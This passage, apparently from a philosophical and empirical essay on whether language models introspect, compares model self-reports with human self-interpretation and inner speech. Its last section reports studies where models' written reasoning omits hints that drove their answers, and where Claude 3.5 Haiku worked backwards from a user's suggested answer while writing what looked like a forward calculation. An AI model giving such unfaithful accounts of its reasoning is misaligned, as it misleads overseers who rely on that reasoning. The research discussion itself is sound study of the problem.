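Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low, and a record of surprise could in principle help it answer. If the program draws tokens at a temperature of 1, their average surprise should equal the entropy of the model's predictions. A lower temperature brings the average below that entropy, and a higher one raises it above.

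An example with three possible tokens, scored 2, 1 and 0, shows the size of the effect. At a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.83. Measured against the model's predictions at that temperature, the average surprise is about 0.56 for tokens drawn at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.99 for tokens drawn at 1.5. If a model kept a running total of surprise minus entropy, the total would fall by 0.28 per token on average at 0.5 and rise by 0.16 at 1.5.

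This is closely related to the method that Mikhaylovskiy used. Write $S$ for a token's surprise, $z_{\text{obs}}$ for its score, and $\mathbb{E}[z]$ for the average score that the model would expect at a temperature of 1. Surprise is $\log Z - z_{\text{obs}}$ and entropy is $\log Z - \mathbb{E}[z]$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The logarithms cancel:

$$S - H = \mathbb{E}[z] - z_{\text{obs}}$$

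Mikhaylovskiy's program searches for the temperature at which the right-hand side adds up to zero over the whole text. A model with a running total would need only its sign. The temperature was probably below 1 if the total is negative and above 1 if it is positive.

Something like surprise does affect a model's later states. G. and Lindsey found that the base version of Llama grew more certain as it continued a text at low temperatures and less certain at a high one. But the models that Song and colleagues tested don't seem to have used any such signal, because they nearly always answered HIGH after a request for a "crazy" sentence. Such a request makes strange words more likely, so they should produce little excess surprise, and a model that relied on surprise wouldn't have answered HIGH just because the prompt said "crazy".

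A model that judged its temperature this way would fail Lindsey's condition on the route, since the temperature would affect the report only through the tokens the model had produced. But it could pass the condition on inference, because a person reading the sentence can't see the model's predictions. Those predictions aren't entirely private, though, since Mikhaylovskiy found that models from the same family, such as two sizes of Qwen, often estimate each other's temperatures well.

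### A summary that contains more than its words

The clearest measurement of what stored states can add to a model's own words comes from research on saving memory. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to divide their written reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The program then deletes the block but keeps the states stored for its summary, which the model computed while it could still see the full block. The model continues from the summaries and their stored states.

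The researchers compared this with a version in which the program also discarded those states and recomputed them from the problem and the summaries alone. The model wrote each summary the same way in both versions, so only the states for those words differed. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B got 66.1% right with the original states and 50.8% with the recomputed ones. The first figure averages 64 attempts at each problem and the second only 8, but the resulting error is too small to explain a 15-point gap.

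Recomputing doesn't restore the original states here, because the program no longer has the full text. Missing information may not explain all of the loss, though. Kontonis and colleagues had trained the model only with the original kind of states, so it may also have processed the recomputed kind poorly.

A second experiment showed directly that the states hold information the summary leaves out. The researchers hid a random five-digit passcode in a block of reasoning, then trained a small classifier to read it from the states stored for the summary. The summary's text was unrelated to the passcode, but the classifier recovered 60% to 70% of the digits, against 10% for guessing. It still recovered about a quarter of them from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone. It did no better than chance on the summary before the block.

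So a model that rereads its own summary can get much more from it than the words convey. This isn't introspection, because the model was solving mathematics problems and made no claims about itself, and an outside classifier read the passcode. Similarly, a person may remember more of a meeting than their notes contain without remembering anything about their own state of mind.

### Whether a stored intention counts as the model's own

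A model may be unable to report information held in its stored states. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the activations at the point where the model had to answer. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time while the model was guessing. By the end of its basic training, the model reached 89.6%. The classifier did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights. Because the architecture produces such traces with little or no training, a model that learns to report one may have no wider access to its own workings.

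The forced-word experiment is harder to interpret because the model seems to use its stored state to answer a question about its intentions. It could do this without representing anything *as* an intention. For example, it could store a prediction, compare it with the word that later appears, and say "I meant to" if they match. It wouldn't have to register that the prediction was a plan, or whose plan it was. Lindsey's fourth criterion requires the model to register what kind of state it is in and that the state is its own, and none of these experiments shows that it does. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly say that a lingering concept, together with a general sense that something is unusual, could explain both their detection and their identification results.

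Some evidence suggests that models treat their own words as a special case. G. and Lindsey gave Llama chats in the same format, varying only whether the assistant's earlier replies came from Llama itself or from a small Qwen model. Llama tracked surprise and uncertainty along almost completely different directions in the two cases. The researchers don't know how Llama tells the cases apart, but suspect it uses a mixture of style, character and comparison with stored plans.

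A variation on Lindsey's experiment would help to settle the matter. Models predict the user's words as well as their own, so a researcher could put the odd word "bread" in the *user's* message, inject *bread* just before it, and ask the model whether the user meant to say it. If the injection made the model say yes more often, by as much as it does for the model's own words, the model would be checking whether a word fits its prediction, whoever wrote it. If the injection changed the answer only for words in the model's own turn, that would be better evidence that the model treats the stored prediction as its own intention.

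## How people learn about themselves from their own behaviour

A model that only checks whether a word fits its prediction may be treating its own words much as it treats a user's. Some philosophers and psychologists think that people also learn about their own minds largely by the methods they use to learn about everyone else's. Comșa and Shanahan draw on this tradition when they leave immediacy out of the lightweight account. If people find out what they think by watching what they do, it seems unfair to deny that a model is introspecting because it reads what it wrote.

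### Knowing oneself as one knows others

Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that each person has a private view of an inner world. On his account, a man learns that he is vain in much the same way as his neighbours do, by noticing that he steers conversations towards himself and sulks when nobody praises him. He has more evidence than they do because he is always there, but it is the same kind of evidence.

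Ryle's view is hard to use in support of the lightweight account, because that account requires a hidden internal state that helps to cause the report. On a common reading, Ryle thought that being vain is just being disposed to boast and sulk, not having a hidden state that causes this behaviour.

In his self-perception theory, the psychologist Daryl Bem made the more limited claim that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour only to the extent that their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (Bem and McConnell, quoted in Greenwald 1975). Suppose someone asks a man whether he likes opera. He has no strong feeling about it, but he remembers buying tickets every season without anyone pressing him, and concludes that he must like it. If he loathed opera, he could answer without thinking about the tickets.

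The main competing theory was cognitive dissonance, which holds that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. Greenwald explains that reminding people of their original attitude should produce more change if discomfort drives it, and less if people infer their attitude from their behaviour, because the reminder gives them a clearer cue.

Bem's condition that internal cues must be weak fits a model judging its sampling temperature, since its tokens are the only cue it has. The condition fits the accountant example less well, because a model that can consult its stored plan has less need to infer the plan from the sentence.

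*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own views. People who believe they chose freely to write such an essay usually move towards the position they defended, as these writers did. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the writers gave their new opinion as their old one, while a control group remembered accurately.

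According to self-perception theory, the change happened because the writers took their essays as evidence of what they believed. If so, the essay produced the attitude, but the lightweight account requires a state that already exists and helps to produce the evidence, as the temperature shaped Gemini's elephant sentence before Gemini judged it. The opera-goer is therefore a better human parallel than the essay writers, provided he bought the tickets because he liked opera.

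The philosopher Peter Carruthers extends self-interpretation from attitudes to judgements and decisions generally. On his theory, people work out their own thoughts with the same faculty they use to work out other people's. The faculty draws on what the senses and imagination supply (including inner speech), together with behaviour and circumstances. He thinks people therefore have to interpret their own decisions much as they interpret a stranger's, but they do it so quickly that they don't notice. Carruthers makes an exception for sensory states such as pain, which the faculty receives more directly.

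The theory predicts that people will confidently misreport their own decisions when the evidence is misleading. It remains disputed. Some autism researchers agree that people use the same faculty to understand their own minds and other people's, but argue that it has a separate way of accessing one's own.

### Explanations that an outsider could have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

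In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", and later had to answer questions such as naming a detergent. The pairs doubled the average frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. But these reports did not match the real influence well. For some target words nobody reported an influence, while for others the number of students who did was up to 2.4 times the number the researchers estimated had been influenced.

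Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour and feelings by judging what would plausibly cause them. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people may only have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody they strongly disliked was there. If so, outsiders with the same general knowledge should offer the same explanations and be right and wrong in the same cases.

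Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and said how each factor had affected each rating.

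The outside observers never saw the file. They answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person. The researchers measured the true effect of each factor by comparing average ratings with and without it. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| What the readers rated | Readers' explanations and observers' guesses | Readers' explanations and true effects |
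|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Equal accuracy proves little about how the readers reached their answers. The other three ratings provide better evidence. If the readers had consulted their own thinking, their explanations should have differed from the observers' guesses wherever common sense was wrong, but the readers mostly made the same mistakes as the observers.

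Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the situation. Song and colleagues make a very similar comparison with a third party, but add the limit on computation.

The study is weaker than its correlations suggest. Each correlation rests on only five factors, so a value of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averaging also hides what individuals know about themselves, such as when one reader warmed to the clumsy applicant more than most people did and said so. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers did have some access to their own thinking. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the comparison with observers is confounded, and that people in these experiments may have been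 responding to cues about what the researchers expected.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several limits of their studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they turned out to be no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. Some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also couldn't show that people would never be accurate. They might be accurate, for instance, if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision and told them to pay attention to it.

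The results also fit the lightweight account less well than they first appear to. A reader who said that the credentials had raised her rating of the applicant's intelligence was probably right. But observers who had read nothing said the same, so her explanation may not have depended on how she reached her rating. In that case, the causal condition would exclude it, just as it excludes Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1, even though hers is probably true. Gemini and Bem's opera-goer both used evidence from the occasion they were asked about, which in Gemini's case was its own sentence. The readers may not have used any such evidence.

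### Defending a choice one did not make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, and say that no experimental research programme continues it. Their own method uses a card trick to show that individuals, not just groups on average, give reasons that can't be right.

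Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked left 354 switched trials. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% in total, counting all those they identified in interviews afterwards.

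Some reasons could only have been about the substituted face, such as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Others could only have been about the original choice, such as when someone shown a solemn woman praised her smile. Independent raters found the explanations of switched choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real ones.

On what Johansson and colleagues call a radical reading, this similarity is a reason to doubt ordinary explanations too, and we would need an argument for thinking that reports are truthful. The similarity can't establish that much, because false explanations could resemble true ones even if most explanations were true.

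The low detection rate also depends on people having no reason to be suspicious. Johansson and colleagues counted a switch as noticed at the time only if the participant showed some sign of noticing without being prompted. They have no doubt that most people would have caught the switches at once if told to look for them. Still, 84% of those who noticed nothing believed they would have noticed such a switch.

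The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) let people choose between two jams or two teas, switched the containers, and asked them to sample what they thought they had chosen and explain their choice. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, the effect persists when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

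Lindsey's forced-word experiment is similar in that the researcher substitutes an outcome and then asks about the intention behind it. Claude models usually disowned the substituted word, while people usually defended the substituted face. This doesn't show that the models know their intentions better, because "bread" was unrelated to the sentence, whereas either face was a reasonable choice, and Lindsey asked outright whether the word was an accident. In a fairer comparison, a model would choose between two similar options, and the researcher would swap its answer in the transcript and ask for its reasons without hinting that anything was wrong.

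### Causes of behaviour and current thoughts

The experiments mostly concern people's knowledge of why they did something. A defender of introspection can reply that the results don't cast doubt on people's knowledge of their current thoughts and sensations. For example, someone who defends a jam they didn't choose may still know how it tastes.

Nisbett and Wilson largely agree. They accept that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they are having, and that they know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. But they think people lack access to the processes that produce these things. For example, if someone asks for your mother's maiden name, the name comes to mind, but you don't know how you found it. An acquaintance of theirs insisted that he did know, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But that doesn't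 explain how he found his uncle's surname.

The boundary is less clear than the reply requires. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Valins and Ray in which people who were afraid of snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless. Yet when asked how frightened they were of snakes, they gave no sign of being less afraid than before. So people may also fail to report some current emotions that guide their behaviour, although a rating scale might be too crude to detect a small change.

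People can also badly misremember their own recent opinions. In another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson report, Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing (transporting pupils between districts to integrate schools). One or two weeks later, they put like-minded students in a discussion with a well-prepared opponent. Most students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. They then recalled having opposed it all along, even though the researchers had reminded them that they would check their answers against the originals.

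A model's self-reports can also concern either a plan or a process. How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 is a question about a process, and people answer such questions badly too. Whether a model had "accountant" in mind when it wrote "an" is a question about a plan. Nisbett and Wilson would allow that a person who had just written that sentence might know her plan better than any observer could. The argument that people, too, only infer such things is therefore weakest for the accountant example. It works better for temperature, which is more like the position of the stockings, a feature of how the choice came about that nobody would expect to discover by introspection.

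### Beliefs that come with the state

Shoemaker (2010), in *Self-knowledge and "inner sense." Lecture II*, rejects the Cartesian view that the mind is transparent to itself, so evidence that people miss the causes of their choices doesn't count against his position. He argues against the idea that introspection resembles perception, in which a tree and the belief that there is a tree can each exist without the other. He holds that for a rational person with the right concepts, being in a mental state can directly produce the belief that one is in it, without observation. His later view, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) summarise, makes the connection even closer, because believing something is partly *constituted* by its relation to the belief that one believes it.

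The main argument concerns an imaginary man called George, who is rational and understands what beliefs are, but is "self-blind". He can learn about his own beliefs only as an outsider would. If introspection were like perception, such a man should be possible, just as a blind man is. Shoemaker argues that he isn't, in roughly these steps:

1. George is rational, so he sees that there is something wrong with saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining". As the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) explain, he won't give himself away by saying such things.
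2. If someone asks whether he believes that it is raining, he can consider the weather and answer accordingly. He doesn't need to examine his own behaviour.
3. George will therefore speak and act just like someone with ordinary self-knowledge, which leaves no reason to say that he lacks it.

Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, treats this argument as one way to support "constitutive" theories. These theories hold either that being in a mental state depends on having true beliefs about it, or that believing one is in a state depends on actually being in it. On such a theory, reading one's own text looks nothing like ordinary self-knowledge, because the text and the state can each exist without the other.

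The argument is most convincing for beliefs. MIT OpenCourseWare raises the question of whether George could hide his ignorance of his desires and intentions in the same way, by avoiding sentences such as "Please close the window, but I don't want you to". Avoiding such sentences wouldn't tell him why he preferred one pair of stockings to another. A model might likewise answer whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France by considering France, without rereading its earlier outputs, but thinking about a topic such as elephants wouldn't reveal its sampling temperature.

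*Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) objects that Shoemaker's argument conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. George, the man in Shoemaker's example, might know what he believes without introspecting. Similarly, a model that correctly works out its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote has learned something about itself, but not necessarily by introspection.

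### Two conclusions from the same evidence

If people learn a good deal about themselves by interpreting their own behaviour, one could conclude either that self-interpretation is a kind of introspection or that people introspect less than they believe. Both conclusions are consistent with the same experiments, and the choice between them depends on how "introspection" is defined.

When people discover that nothing fits a word's definition, they sometimes change the definition and sometimes conclude that the thing doesn't exist. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, and when physicists split atoms, they kept the word and dropped that requirement. When people stopped believing that anyone had a witch's powers, they concluded that there weren't any witches, rather than that witches were ordinary women.

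The argument from people to models needs three premises:

1. People often learn about their own states by interpreting their own behaviour.
2. When they do this, they are introspecting.
3. A model that learns about its states from its own text is doing the same thing in the relevant respects.

The experiments bear on premise 1. Premise 2 is the conclusion that self-interpretation is introspection, and the argument fails without it. Someone who concludes instead that people introspect less than they believe rejects premise 2. On that view, the opera-goer who reasons from his tickets isn't introspecting, and neither is Gemini when it reasons from its sentence, however often people make such inferences without realising it.

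Most of the researchers who produced this evidence don't count self-interpretation as introspection. Nisbett and Wilson say that people's reports about their mental processes don't rest on "any true introspection", though what people do instead may feel like it. Carruthers uses the word only for a way of knowing one's own mind that involves no self-interpretation and differs in kind from how one knows other minds, so he denies that people introspect their judgements and decisions. An advocate of the text route can use these researchers' findings but has to argue for premise 2 separately.

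Kammerer and Frankish's definition provides an argument for counting self-interpretation as introspection, because self-interpretation can be as useful for controlling behaviour as any more direct method. Zakharova objects that a definition based on self-monitoring and control also includes the ordinary self-regulation of complex systems that clearly don't introspect. Kammerer and Frankish's restriction to mental states excludes many of those systems, but it may also exclude a language model's sampling temperature.

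Support for premise 3 depends on which theory of human self-knowledge one uses. In Carruthers's theory, people interpret themselves partly from images and sensations that nobody else can observe, so it gives limited support to the case for a model whose only evidence is text that anyone could read. Bem's theory fits better, because it allows people with weak internal cues to rely on behaviour that everyone could see. An advocate then has to explain why a friend who draws the same conclusion from the same opera tickets isn't introspecting too. The natural answer is that introspection has to be about oneself, and a model reading its own text can meet that condition, as long as the text is its own.

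## Human inner speech compared with a model's written reasoning

A friend can look at the opera-goer's tickets but can't hear his inner speech, which *Inner Speech* (Fernyhough, 2026) calls the "silent conversation with the self". Inner speech may therefore be a better comparison for a model's text than behaviour in general. Many models also write reasoning that the user never sees.

The comparison suggests what we can call the parity argument, since it asks for people and models to get the same treatment:

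1. People learn about some of their own thoughts by attending to their inner speech.
2. When they do this, they are introspecting.
3. A model's written reasoning plays the same part for the model as inner speech plays for a person.
4. Therefore, a model that learns about its own states by reading its written reasoning is introspecting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) gives an example adapted from Keith Frankish. A woman is deciding whether to go to a party with her colleagues. She silently asks herself, "What will it be like?" She remembers earlier parties, and then the words "Henry will probably be there" come to her. Henry is annoying. She ends with "I can't face that; I won't go", and now she knows that she isn't going.

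Suppose a user asks a model which of two flights to book. In its hidden reasoning, the model writes that the early flight leaves only 40 minutes to change planes, which is too tight, and that the later flight is better. The user sees only "Take the later flight" and asks why. The model reads its reasoning and answers that the connection was too short.

### How often people talk to themselves

Psychologists have tried to measure inner speech by giving people beepers that go off at random. In an early study, college students filled in a short questionnaire at each beep and reported an interior monologue about three quarters of the time. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt usually finds inner speech in only 20% to 25% of samples, according to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's review *Inner Speech* (2015). Hurlburt's participants describe only the second or two before the beep, and the researchers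 discourage them from generalising about how they usually think.

Hurlburt explains the gap by saying that almost everybody believes they talk to themselves all the time, and that this belief shapes their questionnaire answers. Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, dispute the conclusion that questionnaires inflate the figures. The methods do measure different things. One of the questionnaires measures how often people talk to themselves in particular situations, and a man could swear at himself every time he drops something but have no words in his head at most random moments.

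Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, found inner speech in many moments but not all, with large differences between people. In Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue*, Hurlburt puts the range at "from zero to 100 percent" and adds that there are no definitive data. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared about 90 adults who reported either very little inner speech or a lot of it. Those with little were worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but no worse at switching between tasks. The study didn't measure how well participants knew their own thoughts, which is what matters for premise 1.

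Still, someone who never talks to herself can presumably tell you whether she is going to the party. Hurlburt and Heavey's participants sometimes report having a definite thought without any words or images, which the researchers call unsymbolised thinking. Some philosophers suggest that these thoughts are inner speech that the person abandoned before it had any sound. Even if that is right, the person has no words to attend to, so these thoughts can't support premise 1.

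Premise 1 is only that people learn about *some* of their thoughts this way, so these findings don't refute it. They do show that inner speech isn't the only way people know what they think. Whether people learn what they think from inner speech at all depends on the role of the words when the woman says "I won't go".

### Overhearing one's own thoughts

Carruthers (2011) applies his theory of self-interpretation to inner speech in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*. On this view, when a woman says to herself "I won't go", her decision is an unconscious event and the sentence is fallible evidence of it, though only she has that evidence.

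Carruthers has two replies to the objection that our own words, unlike other people's, never seem ambiguous to us. A man who says to himself "I shall walk to the bank" doesn't wonder whether he means a river bank. Carruthers's first reply is that the man may have just pictured his local branch or an empty wallet, which settles the meaning without his noticing. Carruthers also suggests that the faculty people use to interpret minds has a built-in assumption that if you think you are in a mental state, you are in it. We sometimes ask whether other people are lying or whether we have misunderstood them, but we accept our first interpretation of ourselves, so we never notice that we are interpreting.

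A reply published with Carruthers's essay raises a circularity problem. Suppose I say to myself that university fees should not go up. This is evidence of what I believe only if I usually believe what I say to myself. But how could I have found that out without some other way of checking my beliefs? The reply allows that Carruthers may be using "interpretive" in a sense that doesn't require this justification.

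A model judging its sampling temperature has an advantage here. Comșa and Shanahan think that its training text probably includes both samples written at different temperatures and explanations of how temperature works, so the model can learn from other people that strange sentences suggest a high setting, without having to check its own setting.

The philosopher Alex Byrne also thinks that people infer their thoughts from inner speech, but by a much simpler rule. Byrne (2011), in *Knowing that I am Thinking*, is concerned with thinking in the sense of "a penny for your thoughts", which covers pondering, wondering and daydreaming. The rule is that if the inner voice speaks about something, you should believe that you are thinking about that thing. (Byrne doesn't believe that there literally is an inner voice, because there are no sounds in the head. People only *try* to follow the rule, but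 Byrne argues that trying is enough to give them knowledge.)

This rule gives people an advantage over observers. If you hear Kylie talking about water and conclude that she is thinking about water, you may have misheard her, or someone else may have been speaking. Byrne thinks that neither mistake undermines Kylie's own conclusion in the same way. He argues that even if she mistook somebody else's voice for her inner one, understanding the word "water" would make her think about water.

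Bar-On and Ochs (2018), in *The Role of Inner Speech in Self-Knowledge*, object that this proves too much. If understanding the words is enough to make the conclusion true, a rule about reading would work just as well: if the words on the page are about something, believe that you are thinking about that thing. Someone who looks up from a philosophy paper and says "I'm thinking about self-knowledge" may be following that rule. Byrne denies that following the original rule guarantees a true conclusion. But the rule then has to be reliable for some other reason, and Bar-On and Ochs point out that a person can silently recite a war poem without thinking about war.

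The reading rule seems to fit language models well. A model processing a page about elephants will have activations that represent elephants, so it could correctly say "I am processing something about elephants", whether it or the user wrote the page. This is a true statement about the model's current state, but it is too easy to make to be worth much. The rule doesn't help a model answer the questions people actually ask it, such as what its temperature is or whether it really chose the later flight because of the short connection.

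### Knowing a thought by saying it

*The Agentive Role of Inner Speech in Self-Knowledge* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that inner speech is something a person does, and that it is a mistake to treat the speaker as her own audience. When a woman says "I won't go" to herself, she is making up her mind or stating what she has decided, and she knows this because she is the one doing it.

The case for inner speech as a form of speaking is partly empirical. Since the early 1930s, studies have detected activity in face and throat muscles while people talk to themselves silently. Brain imaging shows that silently saying a word starts with activity in areas involved in speaking, which distinguishes it from imagining the sound of somebody else saying it. In the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory of how inner speech develops, young children first guide themselves by talking out loud and later learn to hold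 the sound back.

Wilkinson argues that doing something gives a person a kind of knowledge that watching does not. Suppose a man means to make Irish Breakfast tea but absent-mindedly spoons Darjeeling into the pot. A neighbour watching him will conclude that he is making Darjeeling. When the man notices, he sees that he has made a mistake and doesn't wonder whether he has changed his mind. He could also decide that Darjeeling will do, and he wouldn't have to observe himself to know that his plan had changed.

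When people talk, what they think they said depends mostly on what they meant to say, not on the sounds they made. If a cook who thinks the soup needs pepper says "It needs more salt" and doesn't notice the slip, he will go on believing that he said "pepper". A model's written reasoning works differently. If the model strongly favours "pepper" but the program happens to draw "salt", "salt" goes into the context and the model has to continue from there. The model may be able to detect that the word was unlikely, as in Lindsey's forced-word experiment, but the mistaken word stays in the text it reads.

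Wilkinson agrees with Carruthers that a person sometimes first learns of a belief by putting it into words, but they disagree about how this happens. Wilkinson holds that sincerely asserting that the bridge is safe already shows that I know what I believe, so I don't need to hear the assertion and draw a conclusion from it. In Wilkinson's view, we interpret ourselves to check and correct ourselves when something seems to have gone wrong.

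This account has problems too. Bar-On and Ochs criticise the related view that people know what they are thinking because they know what they intend to do in saying it. They object that intentions are also states of mind, so the view explains one piece of self-knowledge by assuming another. Wilkinson answers a similar worry by suggesting that a person can know something without evidence, by being reliable about it, but this leaves open what makes people reliable. Daniel Gregory argues that most inner speech isn't an action, because people don't try to produce it, can't control it and couldn't give a reason for it. The woman, for example, didn't choose to have "Henry will probably be there" come to her. Bar-On and Ochs prefer to say that people directly *express* their thoughts in inner speech, as someone who says "A cup of tea would be nice" expresses a wish for tea without first reporting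 on it. They leave the details for later work.

### How people know that the words are theirs

If inner speech is a kind of action, the brain may also have a way of marking it as self-produced. When people move, the brain predicts what the movement will feel or sound like. Wilkinson suggests that the same happens when someone prepares to speak and then holds back, and that this prediction is why inner speech often seems to have a sound. On a widely discussed proposal, words seem like one's own when they match the prediction, and can seem to come from someone else if the matching goes wrong.

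Langland-Hassan, in *Inner Speech*, describes a common though controversial proposal that people with schizophrenia who hear voices are misidentifying their own inner speech. Knappik (2018), in *Bayes and the first person*, says any interpretive theory has to account for features including a sense of having caused one's thoughts, their special reliability, and the fact that they don't strike us as ambiguous.

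A model also predicts each word before it appears, and some models track how surprising recent words were. But on this proposal, the brain's prediction comes from the command to speak, so it occurs only when the person is producing the words. A model predicts the user's words in the same way as its own, so an accurate prediction doesn't show that the model wrote them. Famous texts written by other people are also easy to predict.

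### Whether learning from inner speech is introspection

Hardly anyone in this debate would accept premise 2 as it stands. Carruthers thinks the woman learns of her decision by interpretation, and therefore not by introspection. Wilkinson rejects the appeal to interpretation, but uses "introspection" for a kind of inner perception and finds it plausible that people never know their beliefs or decisions that way. Byrne offers the premise the most support, because his rule about the inner voice is meant to explain why people's access to their own thoughts differs from their access to anyone else's.

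On the overhearing accounts, the woman has to notice the silent words "I won't go" and then work out from them what she has decided. The inference may be ordinary interpretation, but noticing the words isn't, because only she can do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inner speech as often available to introspection, meaning that each person has a way of knowing about their own inner speech that others lack. So a better defence is that someone could reasonably call the whole process introspective because it starts from something she can only know introspectively.

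This defence is hard to extend to a model. It counts the process as introspective because of how she accesses the words, and a model accesses its words by reading them from its context.

### How a model writes and rereads its reasoning

A model produces its reasoning token by token, like the rest of its text. If it writes "40 minutes" and later "too tight", it can draw on the earlier words and the states it stored while writing them when it produces the later ones. Training encourages models to work things out in this text, and the program running the model usually uses a special marker to separate the reasoning from the answer that follows.

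A model's written reasoning is very similar in function to some inner speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Wade Munroe about mental arithmetic. Someone who will need the number six later in a calculation may keep repeating "six" silently. On a leading theory of working memory, they retain only the sound, so they have to interpret it as the number again when they need it. A model does something similar when it writes down a 6 and uses it several lines later, except that its stored states may carry more information than the written number does.

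But using a 6 to finish a sum isn't introspection for either of them. The person learns nothing about their own mind, and writing the 6 down would have worked just as well. Premise 3 requires the model to use its reasoning as evidence about itself, as when it tells the user why it chose the later flight. Some services delete the reasoning before the user's next message reaches the model. The model then has only its answer, "Take the later flight", and the flight times, so it has to guess its reason as anyone else would.

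### Hidden text and private text

Hiding a model's written reasoning makes it look more like inner speech, and Comșa and Shanahan draw that comparison. Song and colleagues reply that a third party could also prompt the model and assess the text.

The reply works well for temperature, because an outsider can use any text written at the same setting. It works less well for the flight, because the model may reason differently when prompted again and reject the early flight for its price. To learn how the model reasoned the first time, the outsider needs the original text.

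The company running the model can share the written reasoning, though, because it is ordinary text, and anyone who receives it can read about the 40-minute connection. Nobody can share the woman's inner speech this way. She can tell a friend what she said to herself, but the friend has to take her word for it.

Suppose a brain scanner could print a transcript of the woman's inner speech, and a friend could read "I won't go" on it. Her inner speech would no longer be private, but she would still know what she had said to herself in whatever way she does now. That way of knowing doesn't involve the transcript, and it matters more than privacy here because a model on the text route has only the transcript.

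### Hints that models use and don't mention

A model would get little information about itself from reading its own reasoning if that reasoning left out what produced the answer, even if only the model could read it. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* when it reflects what produced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that influence their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to that answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably made the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%.

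A model that explained its answer by reading this reasoning would usually not mention the hint, just as the students who named Tide did not mention the word pairs. It might sincerely report, so far as a model can be sincere, that it had compared the options and chosen the best one. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same problem in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a calculation that involved multiplying a cosine by five, and told it that the user had already got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a normal calculation, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find a value for the cosine that would produce it. Someone who read only the text would conclude that the model had calculated the cosine first.

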